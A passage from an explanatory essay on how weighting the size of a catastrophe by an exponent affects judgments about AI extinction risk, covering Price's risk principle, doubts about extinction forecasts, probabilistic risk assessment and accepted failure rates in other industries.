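The choice of exponent doesn't affect the comparison when AI raises and lowers the risk of the same catastrophe. If AI added one chance in 10,000 of extinction but removed two in 10,000 by helping to stop pandemics, developing it would reduce the weighted risk at every k. The dispute would then be only about the probabilities.

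### Speculative scenarios and small probabilities

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price complains that commentators on AI overlook a basic principle of risk management: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A critic of AI safety who says only that extinction is unlikely has not met this standard.

Price's principle does not require an exponent above 1, because the tolerable probability falls as the death toll rises for any positive exponent k. A higher k makes it fall faster. Suppose a government ignores any yearly risk that weighs less than a single death. It can ignore extinction only if the yearly probability is below one in 8 billion at k = 1, or one in 208 million at k = 0.84.

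Sceptics doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that numerical forecasts of extinction present speculation as measurement, and observes that governments do not worry much about alien invasions. Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts are not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35%, a 35-fold range, for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by 2030.

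*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from nuclear power and aerospace to try to make the estimates more disciplined. Assessors work through the pathways by which an AI system could cause harm instead of guessing one overall figure. This can expose weak assumptions. Nuclear engineers can also draw on records of how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no comparable record for an AI system escaping human control on a global scale.

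A high exponent makes the lack of evidence more damaging. At k = 2, extinction outweighs the 10% chance of 1,000 deaths unless its probability is below one in 640 trillion. Nobody could show that an AI catastrophe is that unlikely, and probably nobody could show it for an alien invasion either. Any scenario that kills everyone would then take priority over harms that are already happening, as long as someone could describe it. The objection has some force even at k = 1, where the limit is one in 80 million. But a person who puts AI extinction at 1% is not relying on a tiny probability, and sceptics disagree with that person about whether the estimate is right.

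Extreme weights can also let speculative arguments on opposite sides cancel out. An opponent of AI regulation could imagine a one-in-a-trillion chance that advanced AI saves humanity from an unknown threat, and at k = 2 that chance would outweigh the 1,000-death accident too. The planner would then have to compare two probabilities that nobody can estimate, and the exponent would not help because it weights both sides equally.

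*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects the failure probabilities that other industries accept. The US target for a nuclear reactor is one large release of radioactivity in 100,000 years. For hospitals and other essential buildings, the US standard allows one sudden and widespread structural failure in 10 million years. The break-even probability for extinction is eight times lower than the hospital standard at k = 1 and about 190 times lower at k = 1.2.

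Zamalloa-Chion thinks many people are too comfortable with high probabilities of extinction, but does not want AI companies to offer clever arguments that the chance is one in 10 billion, or regulators to ask for such figures. A rule with k = 1.2 would encourage such claims, because a developer would have to claim a yearly extinction risk below one in 1.9 billion for extinction to rank below the 1,000-death accident. Zamalloa-Chion would prefer developers to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, the standard British law already applies to chemical plants.
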